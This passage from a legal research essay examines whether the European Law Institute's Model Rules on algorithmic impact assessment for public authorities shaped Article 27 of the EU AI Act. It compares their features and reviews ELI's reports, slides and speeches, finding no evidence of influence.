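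ELI drew partly on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. It lists Articles 6 to 20 as a source for the contents of its report and credits the annexes for questions on training data and critical infrastructure. Some of the vocabulary that the Model Rules share with the final Act could therefore have come from the Commission's proposal. The Act's use of impact assessment also has older origins, independent of ELI. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an ethics note for EU-funded researchers, traces impact assessment from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to the AI Act.

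The scored screening, the appointed expert board and the 30-day consultation are more distinctive, though ELI drew on earlier sources for these too. The idea of the score came from Canada's tool. For the expert audit, ELI cites Canada's directive on automated decisions, the EU expert group, the UK's data protection regulator and a German government commission on data ethics. The consultation comes from the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, which sets the same 30-day minimum. Article 27 has none of these features. All three together would have been strong evidence of ELI's influence, though one alone would have been ambiguous.

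Article 7 of the Model Rules provides for a joint project team and for final tests by the authority itself, and ELI lists no source for it. The Model Rules also consider a system's benefits, which ELI presents as a departure from most other assessment schemes. Article 27 has no project team or final test and does not require deployers to assess benefits. Deployers work from the information that the provider supplies.

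The contents list in Parliament's Article 29a had no screening score or expert board, so the negotiators' many cuts to Parliament's text don't explain why Article 27 lacks them. The comparison therefore gives no positive evidence that anyone copied from the Model Rules.

### Is the duty too light?

The campaigners' complaint about consultation and Mantelero's about the missing mitigation plan point to a wider weakness in Article 27. Apart from human oversight, the article requires the deployer to plan how it will respond when harm occurs, but does not expressly require steps to prevent it. It also gives no method for weighing one risk against another, and a deployer could complete all six of its elements without consulting anyone affected. Mantelero's 2026 note sets out a method with separate stages for planning and scoping, for identifying risks, and for analysing and managing them. The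 note also has a section on participation.

The main argument for Article 27's lighter duty is that organisations will actually carry it out. Small municipalities have few AI specialists, and an expert audit of every benefits system would need many independent experts. ELI itself reserved the audit and consultation for high-risk systems to avoid excessive burdens. The Act also requires the provider to manage risks, check data quality and test accuracy before selling a high-risk system, which leaves the deployer to examine the local circumstances.

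This reply is more convincing for a small lender than for a national welfare agency. The European Law Institute observed in 2022 that the Act covered both the public and private sectors and so had to spare businesses excessive burdens. It argued that public-sector systems deserve more scrutiny, but Article 27 requires the same six elements from both sectors. Dividing the work between provider and deployer also helps less where the danger is local, since a provider in another country may know nothing about a city's seasonal workers.

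Member states could make up for some of this with their own laws. Their freedom to do so is clearest for software that is not AI, because the Act's ban on extra national restrictions concerns AI systems. A parliament could enact the Model Rules for non-AI benefit calculators without conflicting with the ban, although ordinary free movement law would still apply. For high-risk AI used by public authorities, member states would have to rely on Gill-Pedro's argument that an authority free to reject a system may also examine it more thoroughly. That argument is considerably weaker for banks and insurers, because a state that requires a private lender to consult the public is restricting someone else's use of AI, whereas a state that requires this of its own ministries is deciding how to run its administration.

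## What ELI and others say about uptake

ELI has made three claims about the Model Rules and the AI Act: that the rules are compatible with the Act, that they complement it, and that they could inspire legislators. A search found no text in which ELI says the rules did shape the Act. If they had shaped Article 27, ELI would have had good reason to say so, because influencing legislation is one of its declared priorities.

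### Compatible and complementary

In its 2022 report, ELI wrote that the Model Rules were compatible with existing EU law and with "the law currently being drafted", in particular the AI Act. Compatibility means only that an authority could comply with both the Model Rules and EU law. At that stage, ELI was fitting its rules to the Commission's proposal. Gontarz likewise presents the Model Rules as a product of the discussions about the proposed Act.

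The claim that the rules complement the Act is stronger, because it implies that the Act lacks something. According to the report, the Model Rules would add safeguards for democracy, good administration and the rule of law. The European Law Institute said more directly, in its slides for a webinar on 13 April 2022, that the draft Act "does not provide for case-specific impact assessments". A case-specific assessment examines one system in the setting where an authority will use it.

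ELI was right about the gap, and the rapporteurs' draft report left it open a week later. The slides repeated the report's two recommendations in reverse order, with an EU-wide duty before opening clauses, which is closer to what MEPs later did. A listener could have got the idea of an EU-wide duty from the webinar, but campaigners had already been asking for one for five months.

Article 27 has since filled part of the gap, so ELI's description of the draft no longer fits the law. The Model Rules would still add to the law, however. The search found no statement from ELI updating either claim for the final Act.

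The ELI reporter Jens-Peter Schneider presented the rules at a European Commission conference on AI in the public sector on 9 June 2022, three weeks before the committees debated the amendments. His slides list the EU, member states, their regions and municipalities, and countries elsewhere as possible implementers of the rules. They do not include the April slide on the draft Act or its two options. Schneider may have discussed the Act aloud, but the session was about "smart communities", and its hosts, the Commission's research centre and IT department, do not table amendments in Parliament.

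The presentations gave audiences a chance to learn about the Model Rules, but neither set of slides shows a further link to Article 27, such as a listener who later worked on the amendment. Without such a link, the presentations are not evidence that the Model Rules influenced Article 27.

### A project page from 2022

ELI's project page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Public Administration*, still referred to "the law currently being drafted" in August 2026, two years after the Act became law, and did not mention Article 27. ELI writes there that the Model Rules "could serve as inspiration" to national and EU legislators, governments and administrations. "Could" was accurate in 2022, when nobody had had time to use the rules, but ELI would presumably have updated the wording if it had since learned of a legislature that used them.

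Under the heading "Events, Translations and Citations of the Project Output", the page links to the project's events and lists one translation, into Polish, but no citations. The events list, the European Law Institute's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Public Administration: Project Developments*, ends on 8 July 2022 with a talk at a conference on intellectual property case law. It therefore includes no events from the eleven months before Parliament's vote or from the trilogue.

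The list does not cover everything the team did to publicise its work. Paul Craig, another reporter, posted the ELI report on SSRN, an online repository for academic papers, in January 2023. Organisations also often neglect the web pages of finished projects. Still, nothing on these pages suggests that ELI campaigned for its rules while Parliament and the Council were negotiating, as the civil society groups did for their own proposal.

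### ELI's general claims of impact

ELI claims on its *About ELI* page to have "a measurable impact on legislation" at European and national level, but gives no measurement or example. The page also lists the European Parliament and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights among ELI's institutional members. Parliament therefore had a formal tie to ELI when it wrote Article 29a, but this does not show that any MEP had read the Model Rules.

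ELI's 2022 Activity Report is a little more specific. It says that an Advocate General had endorsed ELI's work, and takes this as a sign of ELI's "practical impact" in shaping European law. An Advocate General gives the EU's Court of Justice non-binding advice on how to decide a case. The report names neither the opinion nor the work it endorsed. The opinion came out before Parliament had adopted its first version of Article 27.

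The same report lists the Model Rules among the year's completed projects, with no comment on their use. It also lists four responses that ELI sent to Commission consultations in 2022, none of them about the AI Act. They concerned product liability, the repair of goods, vulnerable adults and civil liability for AI.

The European Law Institute's *Membership Brochure* (2025) quotes Richard Sonnenschein, the Commission's director of justice policies, who calls ELI's projects "a source of inspiration" for the Commission. Praise in a recruitment brochure is weak evidence that ELI influenced Article 27, especially since Parliament added the duty and a different department from Sonnenschein's drafted the Commission's proposal.

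A search of the prefaces, project lists and meeting records in ELI's *2023 Activity Report* and *ELI Activity Report 2024* found no claim about Article 27 or the effect of the Model Rules. These reports were an obvious place for ELI to claim credit for Article 27, because the first covers the year of Parliament's vote and the political agreement, and the second covers the year the Act became law. In the 2024 preface, ELI's then President, Pascal Pichonnaz, instead singled out its work on algorithmic contracts and judicial independence.

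The 2023 report also describes a new kind of event, the High Level Forum, at which ELI presents finished work directly to lawmakers and senior judges. Three forums that year brought together 120 representatives of EU bodies, justice ministries and supreme courts. ELI started the forums after the last listed event for the Model Rules, so it seems not to have presented the rules at one.

Pichonnaz's successor as ELI President, Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, came closest to linking work like ELI's to the Act. In a newsletter interview, the European Land Registry Association (ELRA, 2025) asked her how the Act interacts with soft law, meaning non-binding texts that resemble law. She answered that ethical recommendations and guiding principles had embodied the consensus needed "to trigger and guide" legislation. Her definition of soft law includes model rules, and she had sat on the committee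 of ELI members that the project team consulted about the Model Rules. Yet her examples of soft law on AI are texts from bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the G7. She was discussing the Act as a whole and may not have had Article 27 in mind, but the question gave her a natural opening to mention the Model Rules.

For ELI's fifteenth anniversary, on 1 June 2026, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, one of its leaders, wrote in *El 15º aniversario de la fundación del European Law Institute* that ELI's influence had grown extraordinarily. The ELI work she cited was about digital assistants and automated contracts.

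The European Law Institute (ELI) published *ELI's Impact on the Courts, the Judiciary and Legal Practice* (2026), the text of an anniversary speech by Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge and ELI vice-president. Vos praised two ELI texts from 2024, a charter of constitutional principles and a set of standards on judicial independence, as early responses to automated decision-making. He did not mention the Model Rules, which had dealt with automated decisions by public authorities in 2022. However, his subject was the courts, whose judicial work the Model Rules exclude, and ELI's President had already spoken about its effect on regulation. The search did not find the text of her speech.

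It also found no activity report for 2025 and did not cover ELI's newsletters, so ELI may have claimed influence there. But ELI has a financial reason to advertise any influence on EU law, because a Commission grant provided 31% of its funding in 2023. If its leaders thought one Advocate General's opinion worth mentioning, they would hardly have left out an influence on an article of the AI Act. They most likely didn't mention any because they knew of none, though it could have happened without their knowledge.

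### Who else has used the Model Rules

The most substantial independent use of ELI's rules is Gontarz's article on Polish administrative courts. Gontarz compares the Model Rules with "systemic review", in which English courts examine a whole administrative scheme instead of a single decision. English judges would need outside help to understand an algorithm, and one of them, Lord Sales, has suggested that courts could send the code to an independent commission of experts. Gontarz considers ELI's expert board a similar idea, though the board would do its work before the system is in use. Gontarz thinks systemic review by Polish administrative courts would require a constitutional amendment, whereas ELI's complaint procedure would not.

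Gontarz therefore treats the Model Rules as a proposal for national law and does not credit them with any part in the AI Act. Gontarz also identifies an older source for the assessment duty, a European Parliament resolution of February 2019, adopted more than a year before ELI began its feasibility study. In it, Parliament declared that public and private bodies should not deploy algorithms in decision-making systems without a prior algorithmic impact assessment, unless the algorithms clearly had no significant impact on people's lives. MEPs who wanted an assessment in 2022 could have relied on this position. Gontarz also cites an assessment tool for public authorities that AlgorithmWatch published in June 2021, while ELI was still drafting. AlgorithmWatch later took part in the campaign for the duty in the Act.

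*Digital Administration*, a paper by Hofmann, Mir and Schneider from around August 2022, argues that an assessment of a public AI system should cover much more than data protection. It recommends the approach of ELI's Model Rules because they consider benefits as well as risks. Schneider, the ELI reporter, discloses his role in a footnote.

Their interviews suggest why EU bodies might need such rules. In the second half of 2021, Mir's research group spoke to officials at the Commission's agriculture department and three EU agencies. The authors report that these bodies had no internal guidelines requiring an impact assessment before they introduced a new AI system. One agency, eu-LISA, which runs the EU's border databases, could not check whether its face and fingerprint matching systems had been trained on biased data, because its contractors treated the training data as a business secret.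 Under Article 7 of the Model Rules, the contractors would have had to provide the information needed for the assessment.

Hofmann and colleagues mainly aim to update a separate set of model rules on EU administrative procedure, which Schneider and Craig co-edited. They complain that the Commission's proposal for the Act practically ignored the special features of public-sector AI, and they do not suggest that ELI influenced the Act. The paper shows that an ELI reporter continued to promote ELI's ideas, but it does not count as independent uptake.

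Practising lawyers noticed the Model Rules too. Monckton Chambers' *Philip Moser QC on Advisory Committee as ELI adopts Model Rules* (2022) announced their adoption because one of the chambers' barristers had advised the project. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which had no such connection, pointed out that the rules cover more kinds of software than the Act and are suitable for countries outside the EU. It also called them "oven ready", which is too generous, since a government would first have to fill two empty annexes and set the thresholds for the risk score. The firm's note shows that the rules attracted interest outside Europe, as ELI had intended.

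A citation shows that its author knew the Model Rules and found them useful for an argument, but none of these authors is known to have drafted any part of Article 27. A reference in an MEP's written justification for an amendment would be much better evidence that the Model Rules influenced the article. A reference in official guidance would show that a government had used ELI's work, though guidance issued after 2024 would not show where Article 27 came from. The search found no law, official guidance or assessment tool that cites the Model Rules. It could easily have missed a national document, particularly one in Polish, since Polish officials have a translation to work from.

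An adopted provision that combined several of ELI's distinctive features could be evidence of uptake even if it did not cite the Model Rules. The search found no legislature that has enacted the Model Rules.
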